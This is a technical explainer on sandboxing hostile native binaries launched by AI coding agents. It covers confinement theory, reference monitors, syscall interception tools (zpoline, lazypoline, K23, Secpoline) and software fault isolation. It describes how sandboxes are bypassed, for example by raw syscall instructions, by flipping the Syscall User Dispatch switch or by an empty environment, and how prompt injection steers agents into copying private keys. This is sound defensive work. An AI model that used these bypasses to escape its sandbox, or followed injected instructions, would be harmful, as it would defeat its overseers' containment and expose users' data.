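# Running hostile native binaries from AI agents: what isolation would be needed and why current methods fall short

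## What is a hostile native binary, and what would it take to run one safely?

A native binary is a program in machine code, which the processor runs directly, without an interpreter. Web browsers, compilers, database servers and the interpreters for languages such as Python are all native binaries. A defender who treats a binary as hostile assumes that somebody wrote it to break out of its surroundings, steal data or do damage, not just that it has bugs.

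AI agents run many native binaries. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to reach a goal. One of those tools is usually a command line, which the agent uses to install, compile and launch machine code that no person has read. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), a paper on a Linux sandbox for agent code, estimates that a single task may launch commands dozens of times a minute, which rules out human review. Most people who use coding agents run them without any sandbox, according to *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on isolating such agents on Apple computers. What a sandbox must do to contain hostile code depends on what machine code can and cannot do by itself.

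### How machine code runs

Machine code is a string of numbers in which each short group stands for one instruction, such as adding two values, copying a value to memory, or jumping to another part of the program if the last result was zero. The processor keeps the address of the next instruction in a register (a small storage slot inside the chip), fetches the instruction, carries it out and moves on.

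A process is a running copy of a program, and each process has its own memory. The processor translates each address a process uses into a physical location through a set of tables. If an address has no entry in the tables, the access fails and the program normally stops. A process can therefore overwrite its own memory but has no way to address another process's memory.

The kernel, the core of the operating system, fills in those tables. Processors have at least two modes, and the instructions that change the tables or drive the disk work only in the privileged mode, where the kernel runs. Everything else runs in user mode and is collectively called userspace.

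A program that could only calculate would be of little use, so it needs a way to ask for things. In the Linux manual's *syscalls(2)* page, the system call is "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel". Take a program that wants to read a file. It puts the number of the "open" call in one register, and in another the address at which the file's name sits in its own memory. Then it executes a special instruction. The processor switches to privileged mode and jumps to an entry point that the kernel chose beforehand. The kernel looks up the call number, fetches the name, checks whether this user may read this file, and hands back a small integer that stands for the open file. The program uses that integer in its next call, "read". Linux has more than 300 such calls. (The file's name stays in the program's memory the whole time, where the program can still change it.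 That small detail makes life hard for anyone who checks calls from outside.)

Programmers seldom write these steps by hand. They call a C library function such as `open`, which sets up the registers. But any program can bypass the library and include the special instruction itself.

A process therefore has two ways to affect anything beyond its own memory. It can go through the kernel, mostly by making system calls, though the kernel also acts on its behalf in other cases, such as when it touches a memory page that is not yet present. It can also bypass the kernel through shared hardware whose speed depends on what other programs are doing.

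### What native code can do that a script cannot

An interpreter gives a program only the operations that its designers built into it. Cloudflare relies on this in Workers, a service that runs code from many customers inside one process on V8, Google's JavaScript engine. Workers cannot open local files because they have no function for doing so. Their clock does not advance while they compute, and they have no threads with which to build a substitute. Cloudflare's *Security model* lists "Do not allow native code" before all of these defences.

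The reasons for that rule also show what a native binary can do. It can issue any user-mode instruction. Cloudflare's example is the instruction that empties a line of the processor's cache, which has almost no use except spying on neighbours through timing. Neither a kernel nor a hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) can block that instruction. A native binary can also time the hardware very precisely. On x86 processors, the kernel can disable the timer instruction, but this would break many ordinary programs that use it to read the time. Even freezing the clocks is only a partial defence because, as Cloudflare has acknowledged, an attacker can take the measurements with a timer on another machine.

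A native binary can also make any system call directly, bypassing any restrictions in library functions. It can generate new code by writing instructions into memory, having the kernel mark that memory as executable, and jumping to it. A host can forbid programs from making memory executable in this way, but then JavaScript engines and other programs that compile code at runtime will fail or slow down.

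For the purposes of isolation, a Python script that an agent runs in the usual way has the powers of a native binary. Ordinary Python comes with a standard module for calling compiled libraries, and much of its popular software consists of such libraries. The interpreter is therefore not part of the isolation boundary on a developer's machine, as it is in a service like Workers.

### How such binaries reach an agent

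Hostile binaries most commonly arrive through packages. Many packages contain compiled code, and package managers often run an installation script as well. Language models also sometimes invent plausible package names, and *SideKernel* lists malware that agents install through these invented names as a known risk.

Builds are another source of hostile binaries. A compiler turns source files into a new binary, and the build instructions can run any command, including one that downloads a script and passes it straight to the shell. Agents also download finished tools, some of them inside "skills", which are bundles of instructions that teach an agent a new task. Pirch and colleagues point out that a skill can include third-party programs, and that the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026. Marketplaces offer over a million skills, so the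 documented share is tiny, but the true share could be larger because the count covers only what one service found.

A security analyst may also give an agent a suspicious file that they expect to be hostile and ask what it does. Finally, the model may write C itself, compile it and run the result. Someone could read the source, but agents produce code so quickly that nobody does, and text the model read earlier may have influenced what it wrote.

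None of these routes tells the defender much about what the program will do. Rivet, a company that sells a sandbox for agent code, has a sensible rule here in Rivet's *Security Model*: "How code reached the executor never makes it trusted." (Rivet's own guests are JavaScript and WebAssembly, a portable format that an engine translates before running it, so its product does not answer the question for native binaries.)

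### Buggy, steered and hostile

People use the phrase "untrusted code" for three quite different opponents, and a sandbox that holds one of them may do nothing against another.

A buggy program deletes the wrong directory or fills the memory because somebody made a mistake. No adversary designed it to look for gaps in its isolation, and it usually stops when a restriction blocks it.

A steered program is legitimate software that an attacker causes an agent to misuse. The attacker does this through prompt injection, planting instructions in a web page, a file or a tool's output that the agent's model then follows. The agent might, for example, run an ordinary copy program on the user's private keys. The misuse is deliberate, but the attacker acts indirectly and is limited to the tools the agent has and the code the model will write.

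A hostile binary is written by someone who has studied the environment it will likely run in. It can probe system calls one by one, try odd arguments, race its own threads against the checker, and wait for a better time to attack. A steered agent can download a hostile binary, so the middle case tends to become the last one.

Sandlock's supervisor limits memory by adding up what the program requests. Wang and Zheng consider this enough for "trusted-but-buggy code", but recommend the kernel's own memory accounting against a program that deliberately exhausts memory through obscure calls. Sandlock can also examine each command's arguments before the command starts. Wang and Zheng treat a match on a tool's name as a signal, not a boundary, because hostile code can rename the tool or contain its own version of it. They recommend a microVM (a small virtual machine with its own kernel) over Sandlock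 for hostile workloads from many customers on one machine.

MIT's lecture notes *Capabilities and other protection mechanisms* make a related distinction between sandboxing the complicated, probably buggy part of one's own program and isolating an arbitrary program downloaded from the internet. The latter is a "slightly different problem" because the program's author didn't write it with the sandbox in mind. Either the author must target a special environment, or the host must impose a new policy on the interfaces that the program already uses. An agent that runs whatever it finds nearly always needs the second approach.

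### Why not simply inspect the program?

No checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will ever delete the user's files. If one existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, deletes the files if the result is "harmless", and exits without deleting them if the result is "harmful". Either result would be wrong, so the checker cannot exist. Rice's theorem, a standard result in computability theory, extends this to every non-trivial question about what programs do. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, and a real computer has a finite number of states, but there are too many for this difference to help in practice.

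The theorem still allows checkers that sometimes return "don't know". A virus scanner is one, and it is worth running because it stops known malware with little effort, but it cannot establish that a program is safe. A hostile author can have the binary fetch its instructions later or generate them while it runs, so the code that matters is not in the file being inspected. A stricter kind of checker rejects everything it cannot prove safe. This works if the compiler or a rewriting tool has put the code into a form that makes the proof easy, which is the idea behind software fault isolation. A binary from an unknown source will rarely be in that form.

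Containment doesn't require that prediction. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, the paper that named the problem, Lampson (1973) observed that confinement is a constraint that can be imposed on a program when it runs, not an intrinsic property of the program. Any program can be confined this way, though Lampson accepted that it might then stop working.

### Two papers from the early 1970s

Lampson imagined a customer who gives confidential data to a service, a program that somebody else owns. Access controls can keep the service away from the customer's other files, but it may still do its job badly or pass the data to its owner. If it does its job badly, the customer has the wrong output as evidence, but a leak generally leaves no sign. The confinement problem is to make such leaks impossible for an arbitrary program.

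In the obvious cases on his list of possible leaks, the service remembers the data until its owner next calls it, writes the data to a file that the owner reads later, or sends the data to one of the owner's processes. Less obviously, the service can encode a few bits in the amount of its bill, which the owner must receive. If the system prevents two programs from opening a file at once, one program can signal another by opening and closing a file. A program can also alternate between heavy and light use of the machine to send data to any other program that monitors how fast the machine is running.

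Lampson sorted these leaks into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended for communication. Total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, would prevent them, but he dismissed it as impractical. Half a century later, Cloudflare agrees, arguing that a fully isolated program is useless. In Lampson's workable version, the program must keep no memory between calls, and anything it calls must be trusted or confined as well. The caller must determine what goes into the legitimate and covert channels, and the supervisor must enforce this, slowing the program down if necessary. Where full enforcement is impractical, one can settle for limiting how many bits leak per second.

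Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel "in any system of even moderate complexity", so claims of complete confinement deserve suspicion. He also lets the caller see everything, because the data belongs to the caller. But when the caller is an agent, the binary's output goes into a model that may have network access and may follow instructions in what it reads. Wang and Zheng admit an equivalent gap in Sandlock's pipelines, where the sandbox limits what each stage can do but a compromised stage can still influence the bytes the next one reads.

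Lampson asked where information can go. How a machine should enforce a rule about access was the subject of a study for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported for a panel of experts that the systems of the day could not withstand a malicious user. Their designers had assumed a benign environment, so the existing controls were there to contain accidents and errors. (That is the buggy program again.)

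The panel's answer was the reference monitor. Picture a table with a row for each subject, such as a user or a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file or a device. Each cell lists what that subject may do to that object. The reference monitor checks every attempt against the table, and the mechanism that implements it must satisfy three conditions:

- It must be tamper-proof, or the attacker will simply change it.
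- The system must always invoke it. If some programs run with the check suspended, they become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same conditions.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because otherwise nobody can know that it meets the other two.

Anderson applied the conditions to a commercial system, the Honeywell 635 with its GCOS III supervisor. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but the program called the supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with that check suspended. The supervisor could not serve as the monitor itself, because with its supporting software it came to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and several penetration teams had already broken into it. The same argument also applies to a Linux kernel today, which is much larger.

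The modern name for that "security apparatus" is the trusted computing base, or TCB, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the isolation to hold. It is often larger than a product's name suggests. Sandlock's includes the host kernel, its own supervisor and the agent runtime that embeds it. A container is a group of processes that have their own view of files and network but share the host's kernel. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five sandbox products in *AI Code Sandboxes*, and the kernel version visible inside the one built on ordinary containers was the host's. A program inside a container can therefore reach a host kernel flaw that user programs can trigger.

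Anderson's model assumed that the hardware works correctly. It covers access through the kernel but not Lampson's covert channels, which bypass it, so a defender needs both papers.

### A table of requirements

AI Engineer's practitioners' guide, *sandboxes and execution isolation*, advises readers to write down an isolation boundary as claims they can enforce and test, "not a technology label". This is good advice because words like "sandboxed" and "containerised" don't specify what a program is prevented from doing. The eight claims below apply Lampson's and Anderson's requirements to a hostile binary on a machine where an agent works.

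| Requirement | What must hold | One-line test |
|---|---|---|
| Complete syscall mediation | Every request to the kernel meets the policy before it takes effect | Make each system call directly, with no library, from the first process, a new thread and a child: the policy's verdict applies each time |
| File view | The binary reaches only the files that its task needs | Search the whole file tree: only listed files turn up, and only the workspace accepts writes |
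| Network reach | Traffic goes only to permitted destinations | Try an unlisted address over every protocol, name lookups included: nothing leaves |
| Quotas | Processor time, memory, disk and process count have hard limits | Demand each without end: the binary stops at its limit and the host's other work carries on |
| Protection from kernel bugs | A flaw in the kernel that serves the binary does not expose the host | Suppose that kernel is under the binary's control: the host's files and credentials stay out of reach |
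| Protection from shared hardware | Timing and caches reveal nothing of value | List everything that shares the processor with the binary: nothing on the list handles a secret |
| Clean disposal | No state outlives the run except the chosen output | Run the binary twice: the second run finds no trace of the first |
| Refusal | A missing protection prevents the run | Switch off any one facility on the host: the binary does not start |

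How much each row matters depends on the user. The rows on files and quotas matter even for a buggy program, which can delete the wrong files or get stuck in a runaway loop. Steering makes the network row matter too, because stolen data can leave that way. Kernel bugs and shared hardware become pressing with a hostile binary, and current designs set those rows aside most readily. Wang and Zheng declare kernel flaws and side channels (information that leaks through shared hardware or timing) out of scope, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov leave processor side channels out of their comparison. Both papers state these exclusions clearly, but a good result in either cannot show that a design satisfies every row.

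Some requirements in the table conflict with ordinary use. Cloudflare can block every file-related system call in Workers because the engine finishes loading before any customer's code arrives. A container engine normally cannot, since a native program must be read from disk before it can start. This is why the requirement is to limit the program's view of files rather than block file access entirely.

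The protections in the other rows can be relied on for a particular machine only if the last row is also met. Linux gained its protections gradually, so older kernels lack some of them, and a sandbox that silently skips the missing ones will look the same on an old kernel as on a new one. Sandlock handles this well. At startup it checks which version of Landlock (a Linux facility with which a process limits its own access) the kernel supports, and it refuses to run below a fixed minimum. If the host's settings prevent it from freezing the threads that could alter a command's arguments during a check, it denies the command.

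Passing a test is weak evidence of security. Sandlock behaved as intended in all ten of the allow-or-deny checks that Wang and Zheng report, but that shows only that it works in those ten cases. Anderson made the same point about the "tiger teams" who tested systems by trying to break into them. A successful break-in reveals a flaw, but a failed attempt leaves the system's security unknown. Andronchik and Lokhmakov are similarly cautious in their scoring and never count an inconclusive result as a pass. Two of the tests in the table are analyses rather than experiments. Because nobody can wait for an undiscovered kernel flaw to turn up, the kernel test involves assuming one exists and checking what other barriers remain. The hardware test is an audit of what runs where.

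### Four things called a "userspace approach"

According to many proposals for agents, all this can be done from userspace, without changes to the kernel. "From userspace" can refer to at least four arrangements, which fail for different reasons.

The simplest method puts the checks in the agent's own code. Before it runs a command, the agent compares the file paths with a list or looks for forbidden words. This can restrain the agent's built-in tools, but not a binary that has already started. The binary makes its own system calls without going through the agent's code, so in Anderson's terms, nothing invokes the monitor. The checks are also exposed, because in all four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, the code that controls file access runs with the same privileges as the code that processes untrusted input. A safety instruction in the model's prompt is weaker still, since later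 text can override it.

An interposer moves the check into the program's process. It is typically a library that replaces the usual wrapper functions, so that a call to `open` goes through the policy before it reaches the kernel. Well-behaved software runs as usual, but a hostile binary can bypass the library by executing the system-call instruction itself, or overwrite the library, which sits in memory that the binary controls. The interposer therefore fails two of the three conditions unless something else restricts which instructions the binary may contain.

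An external supervisor is a separate process with its own memory. The kernel pauses the binary at selected system calls and lets the supervisor decide whether to allow them. Linux supports this through seccomp, its facility for filtering system calls. The binary can't skip the check or overwrite the supervisor's memory. But the supervisor has to read arguments stored in the binary's memory, which may change between the check and the use (a time-of-check race). A permitted call also still runs in the host's kernel, which may have bugs that the call can trigger.

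An application kernel, of which Google's gVisor is the best-known example, goes further by answering the binary's system calls itself, as an ordinary userspace program. The host kernel then receives only the smaller set of calls that the application kernel makes. Software that depends on unusual Linux behaviour may not run. A hostile author must now find one flaw in the application kernel and another in the part of the host kernel's interface that is still exposed, or else attack through the shared processor.

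## Can the program be contained from inside its own process?

Checking an untrusted program from inside its own process is attractive because each check takes little more time than a function call. If the checker is a separate process, the program has to wait while the kernel switches to it and back. But a check inside the process shares the program's memory, and a hostile program can try to overwrite anything in that memory. The weakest controls run in the agent's code and finish before the program starts.

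### Lists of commands

A list of forbidden commands such as `rm` checks the text of a command and cannot restrict what a binary does once it is running. Suppose the agent compiles a program and runs it as `./tool --check`. No list contains that name and the argument looks harmless, but the program can delete files without running `rm`.

An allowlist permits only named commands, but a coding agent needs a compiler, a build tool and usually an interpreter, each of which runs or produces whatever code it receives. A list that includes `make` or `python` therefore effectively permits everything. Checking arguments is also difficult because the shell changes the command line before running it, filling in variables, expanding wildcards and inserting the output of other commands. The agent's code would have to reproduce all of this exactly to determine the final arguments, and even then a path inside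 the project folder may be a link to a file elsewhere.

Lists still help against a steered agent or a plain mistake, and they are a sensible place to pause for a person's confirmation. But they can only control whether a hostile binary starts.

### Replacing library functions

The next option is the interposer, a replacement library that puts the check inside the process. Most Linux programs are dynamically linked, meaning they don't contain their own copy of the C library. When such a program starts, the dynamic linker loads the library into the process and connects the program's calls to it. Setting the environment variable `LD_PRELOAD` makes the linker load an extra library first, so that its functions replace the usual ones.

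Intercepting system calls from inside the process adds very little time. *zpoline* (Yasukata, Tazaki and colleagues, 2023) timed several ways of intercepting one simple system call and returning a dummy answer. Replacing the library function added 6 nanoseconds. Using ptrace, the Linux debugging interface, which hands each call to a separate process, added 31,201 nanoseconds.

Replacing library functions through the linker misses many system calls, even in programs that aren't malicious. The usual C library on Linux, glibc, often makes system calls from internal functions that the linker can't redirect, as Yasukata and colleagues explain. A program that calls only standard library functions will therefore make system calls that the replacements don't intercept.

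A statically linked program bypasses the replacement library completely. It carries its own copy of the library code and starts without the dynamic linker, so nothing reads `LD_PRELOAD`. In *Rewriting Every Syscall in a Linux Binary at Load Time*, a developer's account of his own runtime for agents, Limaye (2026) found 363 separate system-call instructions in one statically linked copy of Python 3.12. A replacement library would have intercepted none of them. He also points out that programs written in Go make system calls directly, and that compilers which generate code at runtime can emit the instruction too, so even ordinary programs that are not hostile can bypass the library.

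### Rewriting the system-call instruction

On x86-64, the processor family in most PCs and servers, all of these programs eventually execute the same two-byte instruction, `syscall` (`0F 05`). (An older variant, `sysenter`, is also two bytes long.) If a tool could find every copy and replace it with a jump to a checker, the program's language and libraries wouldn't matter.

Two bytes are too few for a jump to an arbitrary place, which normally needs at least five, one for the operation and four for the distance. Writing five bytes over two destroys the start of whatever comes next, and some other part of the program may jump there. A one-byte breakpoint instruction would fit, but it interrupts the program and makes the kernel deliver a signal, which Yasukata and colleagues measured at 1,342 nanoseconds per call.

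Their own tool, zpoline, gets round the problem with a trick that depends on how programs make system calls. By convention, the call number goes into a register named `rax`. In Linux 5.15 those numbers go no higher than 448. The instruction "call the function whose address is in `rax`" happens to be two bytes long. The tool works as follows:

1. Before the program's main function starts, zpoline claims the memory at address 0. It fills the first few hundred bytes with `nop`, an instruction that does nothing, and puts a jump to the checker after the last one.
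2. It scans the program's code and replaces each `syscall` with the two-byte call through `rax`.
3. The program later wants to write to a file. "Write" is call number 1, so the program puts 1 in `rax` and executes the replaced instruction. The processor saves the return address and jumps to address 1.
4. The processor runs through the remaining `nop` instructions, reaches the jump and enters the checker. The registers hold what the kernel would have received.
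5. The checker makes the real system call, changes it or refuses it, and then returns to the program.

zpoline's detour takes 41 nanoseconds. With a fast network stack attached to Redis, a widely used data store, throughput was 5.2 percent lower with zpoline than with library replacement, and 98.8 percent lower with ptrace.

Address 0 is an awkward place to put code because programs use it to mean "no address". Linux normally leaves that memory unmapped, so a buggy program that follows an empty pointer crashes at once. To preserve these crashes, zpoline lets the program execute the page but not read or write it. It also keeps a record of every replaced instruction and stops the program if it jumps into the page from anywhere else. The method does not work on processors such as ARM, which require instructions to start at aligned addresses, so a jump to address 1 would fail.

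Zpoline scans the program only once, so it cannot replace instructions added later. A browser's JavaScript engine writes new machine code all the time, and many programs load plugins long after they start. *System Call Interposition Without Compromise* (Jacobs, Gülmez and colleagues, 2024) describes lazypoline, which handles these cases by using the kernel to find the instructions.

Lazypoline uses a kernel feature called Syscall User Dispatch. A thread registers one byte of its own memory as a switch, which the kernel reads whenever the thread makes a system call. If the switch is set to "block", the kernel sends a signal to a handler in the same process instead of carrying out the call. The first time a given `syscall` instruction runs, lazypoline's handler receives the signal and overwrites the instruction with zpoline's two-byte call. After that, the instruction goes straight to the checker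 without a signal.

To test this, Jacobs and colleagues ran a small C program through a compiler that generates machine code and runs it immediately, with one extra system call added to the generated code. Their tool, lazypoline, caught the extra call, but zpoline missed it. In a stress test that only made system calls, lazypoline took 1.66 times as long as an unmodified program, or 2.38 times if it also saved the processor's larger registers, which some programs rely on a system call to leave unchanged. Sending every call through the signal took 20.8 times as long. The slowdown was much smaller for a web server, which spends much of its time on other work. When lazypoline didn't save the larger registers, nginx kept about 95 percent of its normal throughput in the worst case.

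These results are impressive for ordinary software, but neither tool is meant to contain an attacker. According to Yasukata and colleagues, zpoline adds no security by itself, and anyone who needs security should add a kernel filter and protect the checker's memory. Jacobs and colleagues likewise offer no guarantee against a program that deliberately attacks the checker. The Linux kernel documentation's *Syscall User Dispatch* page states that the underlying feature "should not be seen as a security mechanism". It is meant to help compatibility layers such as Wine, which runs Windows programs on Linux. The switch that controls it sits in the program's own memory, so a malicious program can find and flip it. The documentation recommends seccomp for sandboxing.

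Limaye's runtime uses the same rewriting inside a stronger boundary. It replaces each `syscall` with the breakpoint instruction and runs the program in a virtual machine that contains a small handler but no operating system. If the program generates a new `syscall` instruction, the processor sends it to that handler too, because the handler is where the kernel's entry point would normally be. The virtual machine, rather than the rewriting, therefore keeps the program away from the host's kernel. Limaye claims that the program can neither detect nor bypass the handler, but he reports no attempt to attack it. The detection claim is doubtful, since a program can usually read its own code and could detect the changed bytes.

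### Five ways in which rewriting goes wrong

Leaving aside attacks on the checker's memory, the rewriting tools zpoline and lazypoline also have flaws in how they intercept calls. Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues (*Clair Obscur*, 2025) examined the tools' designs and code and wrote small test programs to expose these flaws. They sorted the flaws into five classes and built a new tool, K23, to fix them.

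| Class of flaw | What goes wrong | Tools affected | K23's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass | A new process starts without the checking library, or the program turns interception off | Both for the missing library; lazypoline for turning it off | A tracer forces the library into each new process, and K23 stops a program that tries to turn interception off |
| Overlooked calls | Calls happen before the library loads, or through code that the kernel places in the process, or from instructions that the scan missed | Both for early calls and the kernel's code; zpoline for the scan | The tracer covers the startup period and disables the kernel's code; Syscall User Dispatch catches the rest |
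| Mistaken instructions | The tool overwrites data, or part of a longer instruction, that only looks like `syscall` | zpoline through scanning errors; lazypoline when an attacker redirects the program | K23 rewrites only the places recorded in an earlier trial run |
| Address zero | A jump through an empty pointer enters the checker instead of crashing, or the protection against this takes up a lot of memory | lazypoline for the missing crash; zpoline for the memory | K23 compares the caller with a short list of known places |
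| Rewriting during a run | One thread executes an instruction that another has only half replaced, or the tool restores the wrong memory permissions | lazypoline | K23 rewrites once at startup and restores the permissions it saved |

Even `ls`, which lists the files in a folder, makes more than 100 of these overlooked system calls before a preloaded library is in place. The group found the bypass flaw by accident, when one of its programs for testing the interception started another program with an empty environment. This removed the variable that loads the library, which turned the interception off.

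The mistaken instructions arise because x86 instructions vary in length and can start at any byte. The two bytes of `syscall` may appear in the middle of a longer instruction, for example as part of a number. In normal use the processor never treats them as a system call, but it will if something makes the program jump to them. A scan that reads the code from the top can't determine whether the program will make that jump.

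K23 avoids guessing where a program makes system calls by first recording the locations in a trial run with harmless input. It found 7 locations for `pwd`, which prints the current folder, and 92 for Redis. In the real run, K23 uses ptrace, which is slow, only from the program's first instruction until K23's library has loaded. The library then rewrites the recorded locations so that most system calls are handled quickly, and leaves the slower Syscall User Dispatch switched on to catch the rest.

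K23 adds modest overhead. In a stress test of 100 million system calls, it took between 1.28 and 1.39 times as long as an unmodified program, depending on which safety features were on, while Syscall User Dispatch alone took 15.3 times as long. Across two web servers and two databases, K23 kept about 98 percent of native performance on average, compared with 57 percent for Syscall User Dispatch alone. The checker in these tests passed every call on, so a real policy would add more overhead.

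For a hostile binary, though, the study's most important assumption is that some other mechanism protects the checker's internal memory. Gómez Moreno and colleagues explicitly put attacks on that memory out of scope, which is reasonable for a study of interception. K23 makes sure that calls reach the checker, but without the other mechanism, a hostile program could turn the checker off, because the protected memory includes the switch for Syscall User Dispatch and the list of rewritten places.

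The trial run is also a poor fit for hostile code. It executes the binary before K23 is protecting anything, so it already needs a sandbox. A hostile program can also behave differently during the trial. The fallback should still intercept places that the trial didn't record, but the record itself is trustworthy only if the program behaved normally during the trial.

### Protecting the checker with memory keys

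Memory protection keys, a hardware feature, are one way to supply the missing mechanism. The processor assigns one of a small number of keys to each page of memory, and each thread has a register that determines which keys it can currently use. The checker's memory can have a key that is disabled while the untrusted program runs and enabled on entry to the checker. Switching takes a single instruction and doesn't involve the kernel.

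But the untrusted program can execute that instruction too. It could also use a system call to make the kernel read or write the checker's memory, because the kernel has more access than the program. Keys alone don't protect the checker, so a sandbox built on them must control both the dangerous instructions and the system calls.

In *Secpoline*, Sturm, Schelfhout and colleagues built such a sandbox on top of lazypoline. Unlike the K23 study, *Secpoline* assumes that the program may be malicious from the start and may generate and run any code. A special loader gives the checker and the program separate copies of their libraries, stacks and other working memory, so that neither depends on data the other can change.

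The Secpoline sandbox initially makes the program's code pages non-executable. When the program first jumps into a page, the processor raises a fault and Secpoline scans the page. If it finds an instruction that could change the keys, it places a hardware breakpoint there, which stops the program before the instruction runs. It then makes the page executable. Before passing a system call to the kernel, Secpoline gives up its own key, so the kernel rejects any request that points into the checker's memory. It also copies the arguments into protected memory before checking them, so the program can't change them afterwards.

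The group collected sixteen published classes of attack on this kind of sandbox and wrote test attacks for most of them. Secpoline blocked all of these tests. It slowed an SQLite database benchmark by 8.8 percent and the compression of a large source tree by 1.9 percent. Downloading a one-gigabyte file with curl, which makes system calls constantly, took 26 percent longer.

At least one in-process checker, Secpoline, does try to contain hostile native code, and it doesn't require recompiling the program. But Sturm and colleagues assume that the kernel, the processor and their own software have no bugs, and they exclude side channels and attempts to exhaust the machine's resources. The kernel assumption matters most here, because every call that Secpoline permits still runs in the host's kernel. And as with Anderson's tiger teams, the failed attacks don't show that no others would work.

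Secpoline is designed to run large existing programs inside its checker, which fits poorly with containment. Its threat model requires everything in the checker to be free of exploitable bugs. The sandbox itself has fewer than 6,000 lines, but the demonstration put ProxySQL, a database proxy of more than two million lines, inside the checker, and nobody can establish that a program of that size has no exploitable bugs. Someone using Secpoline against hostile binaries would do better to keep the checker small. Some legitimate programs will also fail, since Secpoline blocks or restricts several system calls that a program could use to get around the keys.

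### Software fault isolation: restricting the instructions

Secpoline has to search for dangerous instructions in code that wasn't prepared for the search. Software fault isolation (SFI) instead requires a compiler or rewriting tool to produce machine code in a restricted form, which a small verifier checks before the code runs. If the verifier can't show that the code stays within its own memory, the code doesn't run.

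Wahbe and colleagues proposed software fault isolation in 1993, according to the history in *Software Fault Isolation for Robust Compilation* (2018). They gave each untrusted module its own region of the process's memory, called a fault domain. They split each address into a segment number, which identifies the region, and an offset within it. Extra instructions in the module ensured that it could write only to its own data region and execute only code in its own code region. It could leave through a few exits that the host had chosen.

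For example, suppose addresses are 32 bits long, written as eight hexadecimal digits, and the module has a one-mebibyte region from `7A300000` to `7A3FFFFF`. The first three digits, `7A3`, are the segment number, and the other five are the offset.

Suppose the module wants to store a value at `7A312340`, which is inside its region. Before the store, the added instructions do two things:

- They clear the first three digits by combining the address with `000FFFFF` in a bitwise AND. The result is `00012340`.
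- They put the right segment number in by combining this with `7A300000` in a bitwise OR. The result is `7A312340`, the address the module asked for.

Now suppose a hostile module tries to store at `10045678`, where the host keeps its list of permitted files. The AND gives `00045678` and the OR gives `7A345678`. The store goes ahead, but it lands in the module's own region, so it damages the module's data and leaves the host's list untouched. The code doesn't compare addresses or report an error, because the aim is only to make memory outside the region unreachable.

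A store can cover several bytes, so one that starts at a valid address can still write past the end of the region. An eight-byte store at `7A3FFFFF`, for example, writes seven bytes past the end. The usual solution is to leave the memory on both sides of the region unmapped, so that a store past the edge causes a fault.

The module could still jump directly to the store, skipping the two instructions before it. One remedy is to reserve a register for addresses that have already been through the AND and OR. Every store must use that register, and only those two instructions may change it. The register then holds an address inside the region however the module reaches the store.

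On x86 a program might also jump into the middle of an instruction and execute code the verifier never checked. Google's Native Client, which appeared in 2009 and ran C and C++ code inside the Chrome browser, prevented this by dividing the code into aligned 32-byte bundles. No instruction may cross the boundary between bundles. The code must clear the last five bits of any computed address before jumping to it, which rounds the address down to a multiple of 32. A jump aimed at `7A312347` therefore goes to `7A312340`, the start of a bundle. If the rounding and the jump are in the same bundle, the program can't skip the rounding by landing between them. The verifier can then check every instruction the processor could execute by decoding each bundle from its start.

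This keeps the verifier fairly simple. It goes through the code once and compares each instruction with a list of permitted forms. It checks that fixed jumps land on the start of an instruction, and that every store and computed jump has its safeguard. It rejects any code containing `syscall`, so the program has to use the host's exits to open a file or do anything else outside its region. After the check, the code must stay unwritable, or the program could replace it with unchecked code. A program that generates code while it runs must also submit each new piece to the verifier.

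The verifier checks only whether every instruction has a permitted form. This avoids the impossibility result from the previous section, but it means rejecting some harmless programs. The check doesn't depend on the compiler being trustworthy. If a hostile author alters the compiler to leave out a safeguard, the verifier detects the unprotected store and rejects the program.

### How far can one trust the verifier?

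All of this depends on the verifier being correct. A mistake in its list of permitted instructions could let a program read or write the host's memory. But a verifier, unlike a general operating system kernel, is small enough to be proved correct mathematically. *Software Fault Isolation for Robust Compilation* reports that Morrisett and colleagues built a machine-verified checker for Native Client using a formal model of the x86 instruction set, and that a system called ARMor did similar work for embedded processors.

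The most recent work of this kind is on Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI), a system for ARM64, the 64-bit ARM processors used in phones, Apple computers and some cloud servers. ARM64 suits the method because all its instructions have the same length and start at aligned addresses, so programs cannot contain hidden instructions. LFI's verifier accepts only a subset of the instruction set. *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System* (2025) presents a formal proof that no program the verifier accepts can read outside its own region.

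That is a much stronger result than surviving a list of known attacks, because it covers programs that nobody has written yet. It applies to the verifier's decision, but not to the functions that the host offers at the exits or to the kernel behind them. Like any proof about machine code, it also depends on an accurate model of the processor. Masks and proofs about ordinary execution don't rule out leaks from speculative execution, which the later section on shared hardware covers.

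The proof covers reads, which is important for agents. A module that can't write outside its region can't corrupt the host, but if it can still read everything, it can copy a password from the host's memory. Protecting reads slows a program more than protecting writes, because programs usually load values more often than they store them.

### WebAssembly and the cost of the extra instructions

WebAssembly reaches a similar result with its own format, which an engine translates into machine code. A module's loads and stores use offsets into a block of memory instead of ordinary machine addresses. The engine either adds a check on each offset or surrounds the block with enough unmapped memory to make the check unnecessary. The format has no system-call instruction, so a module can reach the operating system only through functions the host has given it.

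WebAssembly differs from Native Client and LFI mainly in which components must be trusted. Native Client and LFI verify the final machine code, so a compiler bug can't cause an escape unless the verifier also fails. In a WebAssembly engine, normally nothing checks the machine code that the translator produces. A translator bug can therefore remove a safeguard, so the whole translator is part of the trusted computing base.

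The rewriting tools slow down system calls but not calculation. SFI adds work to memory accesses and computed jumps, so it slows even programs that never call the kernel. In the example above, each store needs two additional instructions. If one instruction in ten is a store, the processor executes 20 percent more instructions. The slowdown is often smaller than that, since modern processors can do simple arithmetic alongside other work. ARM64 can reduce the overhead further with an addressing mode that lets a load or store add the lower 32 bits of one register to a base address in another. With a region of four gibibytes, this confines the access without a separate mask.

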